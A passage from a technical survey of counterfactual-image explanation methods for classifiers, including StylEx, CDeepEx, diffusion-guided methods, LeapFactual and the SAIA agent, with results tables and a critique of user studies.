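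The coordinates of c describe what the generator can draw, which depends on the images it learned from. A coordinate that lengthens a dog's ears may slightly change hundreds of the classifier's units, and the classifier need not have a feature for ear length at all. (The linear link in *Linking in Style* also uses a generator, but the edit there starts from a classifier unit.)

Editing a generator's code cannot reveal a cue that the generator cannot draw. Suppose a classifier calls a chest X-ray abnormal when its margin, 2h + 4t − 3, is above zero. The variable h is heart size, from 0 to 1, and t is 1 if the image has a small metal tag in the corner, which one hospital uses for its sickest patients. The generator's code has coordinates for heart size and brightness but none for the tag. For an untagged image with h = 0, the margin is −3, and raising h to 1 only brings it to −1. Adding only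 the tag would bring it to +1 and flip the decision, but no setting of the code adds a tag. A search through the coordinates would therefore rank heart size first and miss the tag, which has twice the effect on the margin.

An edit to the classifier's own features could at least change what the classifier computes from the tag, because it must compute something from the tag to use it. The decoder might still fail to draw the tag, but then the decision would flip on the edited features and not on the decoded image, and this mismatch would alert the researcher.

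With a generator too, comparing the classifier's output for the original images and for their reconstructions can reveal that the reconstructions are missing something, though not what. For example, if the generator redraws a tagged X-ray without the tag, the classifier's probability of "abnormal" falls from 73% to 5%.

### How StylEx trains its generator

StylEx, the method in *Explaining in Style*, builds this comparison into training. Its generator is a version of StyleGAN2, which controls an image through many style coordinates. Earlier research found that a single coordinate often controls a single visible property.

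An encoder E converts a photograph x into a code. StylEx appends the classifier's output C(x) to this code, converts the two together into style coordinates, and draws the image x′ from them. Supplying C(x) in this way is called conditional training, and it encourages some of the coordinates to represent whatever goes with the classifier's decision. The classifier stays fixed while the encoder and generator learn to minimise the sum of these losses:

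- The adversarial loss rewards realistic images, as in Mirror-CFE.
- A regularisation loss, taken over from StyleGAN2, keeps the image from changing too unevenly as the code changes.
- The reconstruction loss adds up the pixel difference |x′ − x|, a perceptual difference measured by another network, and the difference between the two codes, |E(x′) − E(x)|.
- The classifier loss is the KL divergence between C(x′) and C(x), which is zero only if the classifier gives both images the same probabilities.

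The metal tag shows why the last loss matters. Omitting a tag that covers a thousandth of the image adds almost nothing to the pixel difference but changes the classifier's output a great deal.

Conditional training also adds a risk of false completion, because the generator learns what images with a high C(x) usually look like.

### Searching for the style coordinates that matter

StylEx then searches for the coordinates that most affect the classifier. For a class y, the search starts with images that the classifier assigns to other classes:

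1. It changes each coordinate of each image in both directions, redraws the image and records how much the score for y changes.
2. It discards coordinates that raise the average score in both directions.
3. It selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
4. It removes the images on which that change had a large effect, then repeats the selection with the rest, until it has enough coordinates or no images are left.

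The last step produces a varied list, but it can hide an important attribute. If glasses and grey hair both make the same faces look old to the classifier, selecting glasses removes the faces on which grey hair would have scored well.

To explain the classifier's decision on one photograph, StylEx either shows the coordinates that individually affect the classifier's output most or changes coordinates one by one, keeping each change, until the decision flips. The table shows how often changing up to ten coordinates flipped the decision on 1,000 random images, for generators trained with and without the classifier.

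| Classifier | Without the classifier | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Diabetic swelling of the retina | 0.0% | 100% |

The retina result is a real example of the missing tag. Without the classifier, the generator drew only healthy retinas, so no edit could show the disease. For faces, an ordinary generator already had the necessary coordinates. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten coordinates was rarely enough to flip the classifier's decision, but changing 40 flipped it for 94% of the images.

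Like Mirror-CFE's losses, the classifier loss can reward adversarial patterns, so the jump to 100% does not by itself prove that the generator learned to draw lesions. The top retinal attributes did match known signs of the disease, so adversarial patterns are unlikely to explain the whole jump. Running a second classifier on the same images would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Two user studies tested whether people could recognise the attributes. In the first, participants saw two animations of one attribute, then chose which of two new animations showed the same attribute, so guessing would score 50%. They were right 96% of the time for perceived gender, 98% for perceived age, 93% for cats and dogs, and 92% for leaves. With coordinates that an earlier method selected from an ordinary StyleGAN2, they were right 78%, 85%, 65% and 91% of the time.

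In the second study, other participants described each change in one to four words. For all but one of the StylEx coordinates, all the descriptions had a word in common. For example, everyone used "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier. With the earlier method, the descriptions had a word in common for fewer than half of the coordinates.

These results are good evidence that the attributes look consistent, but they do not show that the named property changed the classifier's output. If the coordinate for glasses also deepened the wrinkles a little, people would still write "glasses", even though the wrinkles could have caused the change.

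### What medical experts made of the attributes

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied a slightly modified StylEx to eight tasks on chest X-rays and photographs of the retina and the eye's exterior. A panel of engineers, social scientists and medical specialists discussed what each attribute showed and why it might help the classifier. The table gives some of their conclusions.

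| Prediction | Change that made it more likely | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens, dimmer red reflex | Known signs |
| Smoker | Wider retinal veins | Known association |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Enlarged left side of the heart | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Probably a confounder |
| Poorly controlled blood sugar | Paler eyelid margin | Possible new sign |
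| Male sex, from the retina | More visible vessels behind the retina | Opposite of earlier research, perhaps a quirk of the data |

The eyeliner finding is the clearest example of a shortcut. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, and eyeliner also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. The panel's explanation is convincing, though comparing women with and without eyeliner would test it directly.

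The evidence for the possible new sign is weaker. Lang and colleagues wanted classifiers with an AUC of roughly 80% or more, but the blood sugar classifier reached only 70.2%. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%.) The panel suggested that the pale margin reflects disease of the eyelid's oil glands, which is more common in people with diabetes, but the study did not examine those glands.

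Some of the panel's explanations could also have fitted the opposite result. According to the results section, the classifier rated darker, over-exposed X-rays as more abnormal, but the abstract gives under-exposure as the cause. The panel attributed the effect to portable machines, which hospitals often use to X-ray their sickest patients at the bedside and whose exposure varies more. That would account for either direction, but a counterfactual image is supposed to improve on a heat map by showing the direction of a change.

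In another case, the panel expected a higher collarbone to raise the predicted probability that a patient was Black, because a high collarbone is typical of bedside X-rays and Black patients are in hospital more often. It lowered the probability instead, and the panel then suggested the mix of patients in the dataset as a possible explanation. Lang and colleagues present all these interpretations as hypotheses and say that the method does not establish causes. They also found attributes that the experts could see changing but could not describe or explain.

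### CDeepEx and the colour of the eyes

StylEx needs a new generator for each classifier. Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues, in *CDeepEx*, use a generator trained without the classifier and search its code for the nearest tie. They first find a code c₀ that reproduces the photograph, then minimise

‖c − c₀‖²

under the condition that the current class and the target class are equally likely and every other class is less likely. The condition on the other classes prevents the problem described earlier for decision boundaries, where a third class wins at the tie. A similar method without it often produced images of a third digit.

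One experiment tested whether the pictures depend on the classifier by using the same generator to explain several digit classifiers, each trained on a different number of 8s. As accuracy on 8s rose from 0% to 99% across these classifiers, the pictures answering "why not an 8?" looked more like the strokes that make an 8.

Their best-known case is a classifier that sorts faces into blonde women, dark-haired women and dark-haired men. It was 95% accurate, but when they asked what would change a woman's predicted hair colour, the main difference was in the eyes. The result was similar with a generator trained on another collection of faces, so it probably wasn't specific to one generator.

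Feghahati and colleagues then lightened the eyes of a dark-haired woman directly in the photograph. They report that this changes the predicted hair colour to blonde, and conclude that the network had learned eye colour instead of hair colour. Their plots do not support such a strong claim, because the probability of "dark-haired" stayed above 91% and that of "blonde" stayed at about 8% or less. The classifier did respond to the eyes in the expected direction, so eye colour was one of its cues. Recolouring the hair in the same photograph would show which cue matters more.

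The search also favours properties that the generator can alter with a small change to its code. If reaching a tie requires moving the code by 2 through the eyes or by 3 through the hair, the nearest tie mostly changes the eyes. These distances are measured in the generator's code, so another generator could reverse their order.

### Guiding a diffusion model with the classifier

Newer methods mostly use diffusion models. They add a moderate amount of noise to the photograph, then remove it step by step while pushing the image towards the target class. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, describe a step that amounts to

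x_{t−1} = μ_t(x_t) − σ_t² g_t + σ_t ε

Without g_t, this is ordinary denoising, with μ_t as the predicted cleaner image and ε as fresh noise. The vector g_t is the gradient of a loss that penalises a low probability for the target class, perceptual difference from the photograph and pixel difference from it. The edited code here is the noisy image itself, which has no short list of coordinates to inspect, so the method shows all its changes together in one picture.

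The classifier learned from clean images, so its gradient on a noisy one is unreliable. DiME, the first method of this kind, finishes the denoising at every step to get a clean image for the classifier. When it starts from step 60, it runs 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 denoising steps for a single counterfactual. ACE starts from an adversarial change and uses the diffusion model to make it more meaningful.

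MaskDiME estimates the clean image in a single step:

x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t)) / √ᾱ_t

This estimate is fast but crude. Used alone, it flipped only 55% of decisions about smiles, and the images were poor. A stronger gradient flipped all of them but left visible artefacts. The largest improvement came from masks that confine the edit to the pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest, which reduced the FID from 15.94 to 0.71. For smiles, the masks cover about 5% of the image before being widened slightly. MaskDiME is more than 30 times as fast as DiME.

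*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the noise at one level throughout. It mixes 60% of the photograph with 40% noise, then adjusts this mixture up to 15 times. After each adjustment, a network trained to predict the clean image does so, and the process stops once the target class reaches a probability of 85%. The table compares the methods on smiles in CelebA. The last column gives the average number of facial attributes that changed.

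| Method | Flip rate | FID | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 3.17 | 3.72 |
| ACE | 97.6% | 1.27 | 2.94 |
| FastDiME | 99.0% | 4.18 | 3.12 |
| MaskDiME | 100% | 0.71 | 2.78 |
| FiRe | 100% | 0.69 | 1.71 |

FiRe made 1,000 images in 6.4 minutes, about a third of MaskDiME's time. But FiRe needs a new clean-image network for each dataset, while MaskDiME reuses an existing diffusion model. Training the network for CelebA took 20.4 hours on four graphics processors, so at these speeds FiRe would save time overall only after roughly 96,000 images.

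The FID values are low partly because the masks leave most of each image as the original photograph, a bias that Guo and colleagues acknowledge. As in Mirror-CFE, the masks would also prevent the pictures from properly showing a cue that covers the whole image, such as a stain.

Faces are also an easy case. On three pairs of similar ImageNet classes, such as cougars and cheetahs, MaskDiME flipped at least 99.7% of decisions and DiME flipped none, but MaskDiME's FID was between 32 and 38. Zeng and colleagues tested FiRe on faces and on removing pacemakers from chest X-rays. The pacemaker test shows that FiRe can remove a known cue, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

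### LeapFactual and classifiers without gradients

LeapFactual, by Cao and colleagues, needs only the classifier's labels, whereas all these diffusion methods need its gradient. It uses flow matching, which trains a network to move points from one distribution to another. If c₁ is the generator code of an image that the classifier labels y, and c₀ is a random code, the network learns to predict the direction c₁ − c₀ from the point (1 − t)c₀ + tc₁, the time t and the label y.

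LeapFactual edits an image by running this flow backwards with the current label, which removes information about the current class, and then forwards with the target label, which adds information about the target class. It repeats this in small steps, mixing the two classes gradually, until the classifier's label changes. The images that improved the galaxy classifier were made by moving further forward, which places them further inside the target class.

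On handwritten digits, 98.7% of LeapFactual's images received the target label, compared with 82.8% for a gradient search through the same generator's code. Cao and colleagues also imitated a human judge by having CLIP label computer-generated faces as smiling or not, and they did not use CLIP's gradients. After 20 small steps, 99.3% of the edited faces had the target label.

Because LeapFactual does not use the classifier's internals, its edits may not show which features the classifier relies on. Suppose one classifier recognises freight cars by their rails and another by their bodies, but both label every training image the same way. LeapFactual would learn the same flow for both, so the edited pictures would follow the same kind of path and could differ only in where along it the label changed. They would show how the labelled groups differ, including differences that neither classifier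 uses.

### Named concepts inside the generator

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) presents C-VCE, a method that makes the edit easier to describe. A layer halfway through its diffusion network predicts named concepts, such as "smiling" and "young". The network is trained to predict both the noise and the concepts accurately. When a user changes "smiling" from 0 to 1, the rest of the network generates an image to match. A gradient mask keeps the other regions close to the original.

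For smiles, C-VCE changed the photographs less than L-DVCE, another diffusion method, did, with an average pixel difference of 0.0156 against 0.0227. C-VCE flipped slightly fewer decisions (97.9% against 99.8%), although the abstract says it matches or improves flip rates.

Adding beards to women gave a much larger difference. L-DVCE flipped the classifier's decision in 74.8% of attempts and C-VCE in 1.3%, because bearded women are very rare in CelebA and C-VCE mostly left the faces without beards. Oueslati and colleagues present this as respect for the data. It may help produce plausible portraits, but it makes C-VCE less useful for explaining a classifier. Someone who saw only C-VCE's images could conclude that the beard classifier hardly responds to beards on women, when the generator had rarely drawn any.

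The names also reflect what the generator learned. When the user asked for a male face, C-VCE kept long hair but removed makeup, following the correlations in its training data. A classifier's response to that image could therefore be due to the missing makeup.

### Closed classifiers and unidentified features

Generators can produce convincing images. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, eye specialists could hardly distinguish retinal images made by a guided diffusion model from real ones. Generator-based methods also test the complete classifier on an actual picture, and they don't need a decoder for the classifier's features.

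Only some of these methods work without access to the classifier's internals. LeapFactual needs only labels. StylEx's search needs only the classifier's scores, but training its generator requires gradients because it uses a classifier loss. DiME, MaskDiME and FiRe need gradients for every image they generate.

None of these methods identifies which internal features were responsible for the decision. But if the classifier is open and has a linear head, a researcher can work this out afterwards by encoding both images and multiplying each unit's change by its weight difference. Suppose a generator turns the 7 from the toy head into a 9, and the three units change as follows.

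| Unit | Before | After | Weight for "9" minus weight for "7" | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top bar | 2.0 | 1.8 | −0.8 | +0.16 |
| Slanted stem | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed loop | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.5 | +1.25 |

The margin rises from −0.6 to 0.81, and the loop accounts for nearly all of the increase. The stem changes most but has no effect on the margin. Changing only the loop would still flip the head's decision, while changing only the top bar would not. In a real network, the increase would probably be spread over many more units.

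## Whether the decoded image shows what the classifier relies on

Someone who compares the decoded images from before and after an edit will usually conclude that the classifier relies on whatever changed between them. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The edit to the feature vector makes the head choose a different class.
2. The decoded image carries the edit, and the whole classifier chooses the different class for it too.
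3. The visible difference between the images is the edit and not something the decoder added.
4. People name the difference correctly and can then predict the classifier's decisions on new images.

Each premise can fail even if the ones before it hold. In the fireboat test, for instance, three quarters of the water-jet edits that changed the classifier's decision in feature space did not change it after the edited features were decoded into images.

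### Feature vectors that no photograph produces

Checking that an edit flips the head's decision takes a single calculation. The main objection to treating the flip as evidence is that the classifier may not produce the edited vector for any photograph. If so, the flip is not evidence of how the classifier treats photographs.

Keeping each unit within its normal range does not solve this. Suppose digits with a strong top bar rarely have a closed loop, so that the two units have a correlation ρ of −0.9. Let a and b be the units' distances from their averages, in standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance d measures how unusual the combination is:

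d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

A digit with a strong bar and hardly any loop, at a = 1.5 and b = −1.5, has a distance of 1.5. Raising the loop unit to b = 1.5 increases the distance to 6.7, although neither value is unusual on its own.

Bender and colleagues acknowledge that DiDAE's limits on each coefficient have the same weakness. A researcher could calculate the distance for every edit and reject any that is further out than nearly all the training photographs. But estimating the correlations among thousands of units takes many images, and a vector that passes could still be impossible.

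Decoding offers a way around the objection. Even if the feature extractor would never produce the edited vector, the decoded image x′ is an actual image, and the extractor produces the vector F(x′) from it. The head's decision on F(x′) is therefore the classifier's decision on x′. This leaves open whether x′ contains the edit.

### Whether the decoded image carries the edit

A verified flip requires the intended feature to move in the right direction, but not by any minimum amount. Suppose the original margin is −2, and moving by 1 along the edited direction v raises it by 1.5. An edit of length 2 then gives a margin of +1, which is a flip in feature space. Suppose also that the decoder renders the edit weakly, so the re-encoded image has moved only 0.4 along v. If its margin is still +0.5, the flip counts as verified.

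The movement along v explains only 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 points of the total increase of 2.5. Without the other changes, the margin would be −1.4 and the decision would not have flipped. If the classifier has a linear head on the edited features and v has length 1, this contribution is exactly

(wᵀv) · vᵀ(F(x′) − z)

A stricter test would count a flip only if this amount alone is enough to flip the decision. For the freight-car classifier, which uses different features from the dictionary, the calculation is possible only for the linear copy.

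The other changes could be visible additions by the decoder or patterns that people cannot see, which are the harder problem.

### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that the search described by Wachter and colleagues can produce both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. It looks for a small change that gives the desired output, without requiring that a person can see or understand the change. Searching over feature vectors instead of pixels changes how the search measures distance but does not add that requirement.

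Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derive upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can be. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that the two differ in the meaning of what changed. They conclude that satisfactory explanations of neural networks will require ways to interpret the networks' internal features.

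Freiesleben proposes two formal differences between adversarial examples and counterfactuals. Only an adversarial example must be misclassified, and only a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original, since an adversarial example just has to be close enough. In one of his examples, a bank's system would grant a loan if the applicant earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer outstanding loan. The system would also grant it if she falsely claimed to have two more pets. The false claim is adversarial because it fools the system without changing anything about the applicant.

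Comparing the new decision with the true label works poorly for finding shortcuts, as three edits show.

| Edit that flips the decision | Is the new class correct? | Can a person name the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the loop of a 7 to make a 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Adding rails to a photograph of a passenger car | No | Yes |
| Adding faint noise to a 7 | No | No |

For explaining a classifier, it is more useful to sort changes by whether a person can see and name them than by whether the resulting prediction matches the true label. The rails cause a misclassification, so sorting by the true label would group them with the noise, even though they are what someone looking for a shortcut wants to find.

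A change that nobody can name may still be something the classifier relies on. One theory of adversarial examples that Freiesleben reviews is that they exploit patterns that predict the labels in the training data but people do not use. The compression traces in *Invisible Shortcuts* were such a pattern.

### Measures for detecting adversarial changes

Many methods use a generator to keep their images realistic. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that this does not exclude adversarial examples, because a classifier's scores also fluctuate among realistic images. A search can exploit a local fluctuation that is not typical of the classifier's behaviour. They therefore use several measures besides Gain:

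- The flip rate is the share of attempts that change the classifier's decision.
- The non-adversarial rate is the share of those flips that carry over to a second network trained to imitate the classifier.
- The dominant rate checks whether the counterfactuals change the feature that matters most. If that feature wins 80% of conflicts with a weaker one but dominates only 40% of the counterfactuals, the rate is 50%.
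- Sparsity is 1 minus the ratio of the average attribute change to the largest one, with the largest left out of the average. Changes of 4, 1, 1 and 0 give 1 − 0.67/4 = 0.83.
- Diversity is 1 minus the cosine between the attribute changes in two counterfactuals for the same image. It is 0 if both change the same attributes in the same proportions, and 1 if they change entirely different ones.

For ordinary faces, the attribute changes come from another network that scores 40 properties, such as smiling and hair colour. The table shows results, in percentages, for a ResNet-18 that detects smiles. The researchers had added a copyright tag to the corner of the photographs so that the tag correlated with smiling.

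| Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Gain | Dominant rate | Diversity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 37.8 | 70.0 | 1.8 | 29.3 |
| DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 3.0 | 74.7 | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 8.3 | 86.6 | 0.1 | 7.9 |
| SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 69.6 | 81.7 | 30.9 | 72.5 |

DiME flipped the classifier's decision in 88.5% of attempts, but only about one in eight of those flips, or 11% of all attempts, carried over to the second network. The non-adversarial rate can also mislead if read alone. On the synthetic squares, ACE had a non-adversarial rate of 100% but flipped only 3.4% of decisions.

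SCE, the method introduced in the paper, follows the gradients of a smoothed imitation of the classifier. This probably gives it an advantage on the non-adversarial rate, because the second network is also an imitation, though trained separately. Realistic images still matter, since removing the diffusion model from SCE lowered the non-adversarial rate on squares from 96.1% to 41.4% and Gain from 93.4 to 32.8.

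The October 2026 DiDAE paper, which has the same first author, acknowledges a gap in this approach. Networks trained on the same data can share weaknesses, so one adversarial pattern could fool them all. That pattern would count as a flip in both the classifier and the second network. If it also fooled the network that measures attributes, it could score well on sparsity, diversity and a revised version of the dominant rate.

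Bender and colleagues suspect that this happened with SCE on faces. Nearly all its flips carried over to the second network, but many of the images contained mask-like shapes and odd textures. Their 2025 paper had interpreted similar edits more favourably. In its smile examples, SCE covered the mouth with heavy makeup or outlined the face in black, and the paper presented these as two different ways of making the classifier less likely to detect a smile. The measures cannot show which interpretation is right.

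The DiDAE paper treats Gain as unaffected by the problem, but does not test this by calculating Gain for deliberately adversarial images. SCE had the second-highest Gain on faces, so if Gain is unaffected, at least some of SCE's edits must have been meaningful. Gain is calculated over a whole set of images, so a high value does not show that any particular edit is meaningful.

### Attacks on a generator's code as explanations

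Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, use an adversarial attack as the explanation method. They find the generator code c of a photograph, then repeat the step

c ← c + η · ∇f(G(c))

Here G is the generator, f is the classifier's score for the target class, and η is the step size. The gradient ∇f gives the direction in code space that raises the score fastest. The search stops when the score reaches a chosen target. No term penalises distance from the original, so the method relies on the generator to keep the changes meaningful.

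The changes to handwritten digits were easy to see. When a classifier had wrongly classified a 6 as a 0, the attack lengthened the stroke at the top left until the output changed to 6. For a smile classifier, three of the six example faces changed obviously and three only subtly. A generator that draws only realistic faces would exclude pixel noise, but not the fluctuations among realistic images raised as a concern in the 2025 desiderata paper. Running a second classifier on the images would be one way to check for these fluctuations.

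Goldwasser and Hooker also describe each counterfactual with attribute scores:

φ_a = g_a(x′) − g_a(x)

The function g_a estimates the probability that an image has attribute a. An attribute's score is the change in this probability, so if the probability of lipstick falls from 0.9 to 0.2, lipstick scores −0.7. The summary for a classifier is the average of these scores over 100 faces, with the sign reversed for counterfactuals that lower the classifier's output. For classifiers of youth, attractiveness and gender, the main attributes included makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows.

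These scores measure how the picture changed, but they don't show which changes affected the classifier's decision. Makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows often occur together in celebrity photographs, so the generator may change all three even if the classifier responds to only one. The scores can also miss the most visible change. One counterfactual for the gender classifier removed the person's hair below the ears, but hair length received no score because it was not on the list of attributes.

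### Separating the edit from the decoder's additions

False completion causes the same problem for edits to the classifier's own features. Suppose an edit raises a feature for blond hair, the decoder also adds makeup, and the classifier changes its answer to "young". Comparing the two images can't show which change affected the answer, but testing the classifier on each change separately can. The margins for "young" might be as follows.

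| | No makeup | Makeup |
|---|---|---|
| Dark hair | −2.0 | +0.4 |
| Blond hair | −1.5 | +0.9 |

Changing the hair alone does not flip the decision, but adding makeup alone does. Someone who saw only the top left and bottom right images, and knew that the edit concerned hair, would wrongly conclude that the change in hair flipped the decision. The added makeup still shows that the classifier responds to makeup.

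The two missing images must come from a source other than the decoder that mixed the changes. Tariq and colleagues painted features into photographs of birds by hand, which works for a few images. A program that draws images from adjustable settings can change one property exactly, but only in artificial images. Text-controlled image editors work on ordinary photographs but may make unrequested changes.

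### Whether the pictures help people predict anything

The fourth premise has to be tested with people, which is uncommon. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which only 36 of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations included a user evaluation. In one of the few tests with images, 26 people classified birds. They were right 77.8% of the time with explanations that highlighted counterfactual regions, 74.3% with another kind of highlighting and 71.1% without explanations. With so few participants, these differences could easily be due to chance.

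In a larger experiment with 323 crowdworkers, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether pictures of what a unit responds to help people predict its behaviour. Each trial showed a photograph that strongly activated one unit of an ImageNet classifier, and two copies of it, each with a square covering a different part. Participants chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more, so guessing would score 50%.

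Some participants saw only these images. Others also saw nine reference images that activated the unit strongly. These were synthetic images optimised for the unit, photographs, partly blurred photographs, or a mixture of synthetic images and photographs.

| Help available | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No reference images | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66–67% |
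| Simple rule: choose the copy that hides less of the main object | 63% |

The synthetic images helped people a little, but no more than ordinary photographs did, and people who saw them scored only four points higher than a rule that ignores the unit. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain this, since the two lead authors scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers. Results also varied between units. People could easily predict a unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but for other units their accuracy was close to chance.

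This evidence about counterfactual images is indirect, because the reference images showed what activates a unit, whereas images from before and after an edit show a change, which may better help people predict the effects of other changes. The participants also predicted a unit's activation, not a classifier's decision. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a clear-looking picture gives people an accurate understanding.

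### The counterfactuals people make themselves

Delaney and colleagues asked people to produce counterfactuals instead of judging them. Forty-two computer science students edited 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified. For each digit, they saw the wrong label and the correct one, then added or erased pixels to help the program get it right. The researchers told half of them to make the smallest possible changes, and compared all the students' edits with those of four algorithms, including Wachter and colleagues' search.

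Even when asked to change as little as possible, people made much larger changes than three of the four algorithms. The fourth, Revise, searches a generator's code and made changes of similar or greater size to people's. When the researchers repeatedly switched off random parts of the network, its average confidence was 0.94 for the human edits and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the algorithms' images.

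In a pilot study with five people and 30 simple drawings, the participants tended to add whole parts, such as rotor blades on a helicopter that the network had mistaken for a mushroom. The algorithms instead changed a few pixels or failed to produce an image.

Delaney and colleagues averaged all the participants' edited versions of each image before comparing them with the algorithms' images. The averaging does not explain the large changes, because an averaged image cannot be further from the original than the individual versions are on average. But it may have made the human edits look more typical of the correct class.

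The study supports showing people large, recognisable changes, but not judging an explanation by its similarity to what people draw. The participants saw the network's mistakes but had no other information about how it worked, so their edits showed what they thought a 5 or a helicopter should look like. A counterfactual that exposes a shortcut ought to look different from those edits. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals resembling typical members of a class, but the task measured what people draw, not which explanations they prefer or learn from.

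### Finding biases with an invertible network

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports the most relevant test, because the researchers knew which properties the classifier used. Their program drew two kinds of abstract animal, each built from eight blocks. The two kinds differed in whether one pair of legs pointed inwards or outwards. In images where the legs were in between, the researchers made colour predict the class. Block shape correlated with leg position only when that position was already clear, so it added no information. The background was unrelated to the class.

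They trained an invertible network that classified 96.7% of test images correctly, then changed one property at a time and recorded how the score changed. The last column shows the fraction of the variation in score change that a straight-line fit to the change in that property explains. A value near 1 means that changing the property moves the score in a consistent direction.

| Property changed | Decisions flipped | Variation explained |
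|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Sideways rotation | 3.5% | 0.001 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.006 |

Bending flipped almost as many decisions as block shape did, but it raised the score as often as it lowered it. Ranking properties by the number of flips can therefore place an irrelevant property close to a relevant one. Recording whether a change consistently moves the score in one direction would help to tell them apart.

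In the main study, 240 people each saw one of three explanations and rated each property as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier. One group saw rows of counterfactual images, made by moving feature vectors along w and running the network backwards. Another saw images that illustrated automatically discovered concepts. The third saw a grid of 50 ordinary images, sorted into five columns by the classifier's score.

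People gave better answers with the grid than with the concepts. Those who saw the counterfactuals did about as well overall as those who saw the grid, though they identified some properties more accurately. In an earlier study with 50 people, participants had struggled to find both biases with the grid, confirming that it left room for improvement.

This result is a serious problem for the fourth premise. An invertible network has an exact inverse, so there was no separate decoder to weaken the edit or fill in missing details. The pictures were accurate but still had no overall advantage over a sorted set of ordinary images. This may be because moving along w changes every property the head uses at once, so viewers have to separate them. Edits along one dictionary direction might be easier to understand, but the study did not include any.

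The ratings tested whether people could name the relevant properties, not whether they could predict the classifier's decisions on new images. People's approval would have been a poor substitute for either test, because participants in pilot studies judged a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some later tests didn't measure prediction either. For example, the pathologists who compared SCALE's images in 2026 judged how plausible the tissue looked and whether it matched the target, not how the classifier would respond to other slides.

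### Testing named attributes with an agent

Once someone has named the visible change, a method that doesn't use the decoder can test whether the classifier relies on the named attribute. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built SAIA, an agent that runs such tests automatically. SAIA is a language model with tools for running the classifier and for generating and editing images from text instructions. It needs only the classifier's scores.

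SAIA starts with a class, such as "teacher", and works in rounds:

1. It looks at images with high scores and suggests an attribute that might explain them, such as a classroom.
2. It generates or edits images to vary that attribute, and revises its explanation in light of the scores.
3. A separate language model writes descriptions of new images, all showing the class but only half of them having the attribute. An image generator then draws them.
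4. If the scores for the two halves are not different enough, SAIA looks for the reason and starts another round.

It usually stopped after two to four rounds. The third step resembles the prediction test in the fourth premise, because the explanation must predict scores for images that weren't used to form it.

To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 artificial recognition models with known biases. Each combined an object detector with a detector for an attribute, and lowered the object's score when the attribute was missing, so one model, for example, recognised birds better on beaches. SAIA's explanations predicted the models' scores better than explanations from three alternatives, including an agent that did not check its conclusions. When another language model compared explanations of the strongly biased models with the known biases, it chose SAIA's in 59% to 62% of cases, a modest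 advantage.

Combinations of attributes were harder. Five models required two attributes, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA found both in four of them. Another five responded to either of two attributes, and SAIA found both in only one of them, probably because it stopped searching after finding the first. Li and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far weaker than current models, so these figures probably understate what such an agent can do now.

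SAIA also examined two widely used models. It found that CLIP gives higher scores to teachers in classrooms and scientists in traditional laboratories, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, detects pedestrians with higher confidence at crosswalks. However, generated images of teachers with and without classrooms may differ in other ways. The generator might add more children, books or formal clothes to the classroom images, which would be another case of false completion, from a different model.

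SAIA is therefore an imperfect check with different weaknesses. It does not depend on the classifier's feature vector or on a decoder trained to read it, so a mistake in either is unlikely to recur in its images. But it can test only attributes that a language model proposes and an image generator can draw. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's priors explain why SAIA did worse on unusual biases, such as a preference for aprons worn by men. A counterfactual image could suggest an attribute that the agent would not have proposed. The agent could then test that attribute, for example by adding a receding track to photographs of passenger cars while leaving the cars in place.
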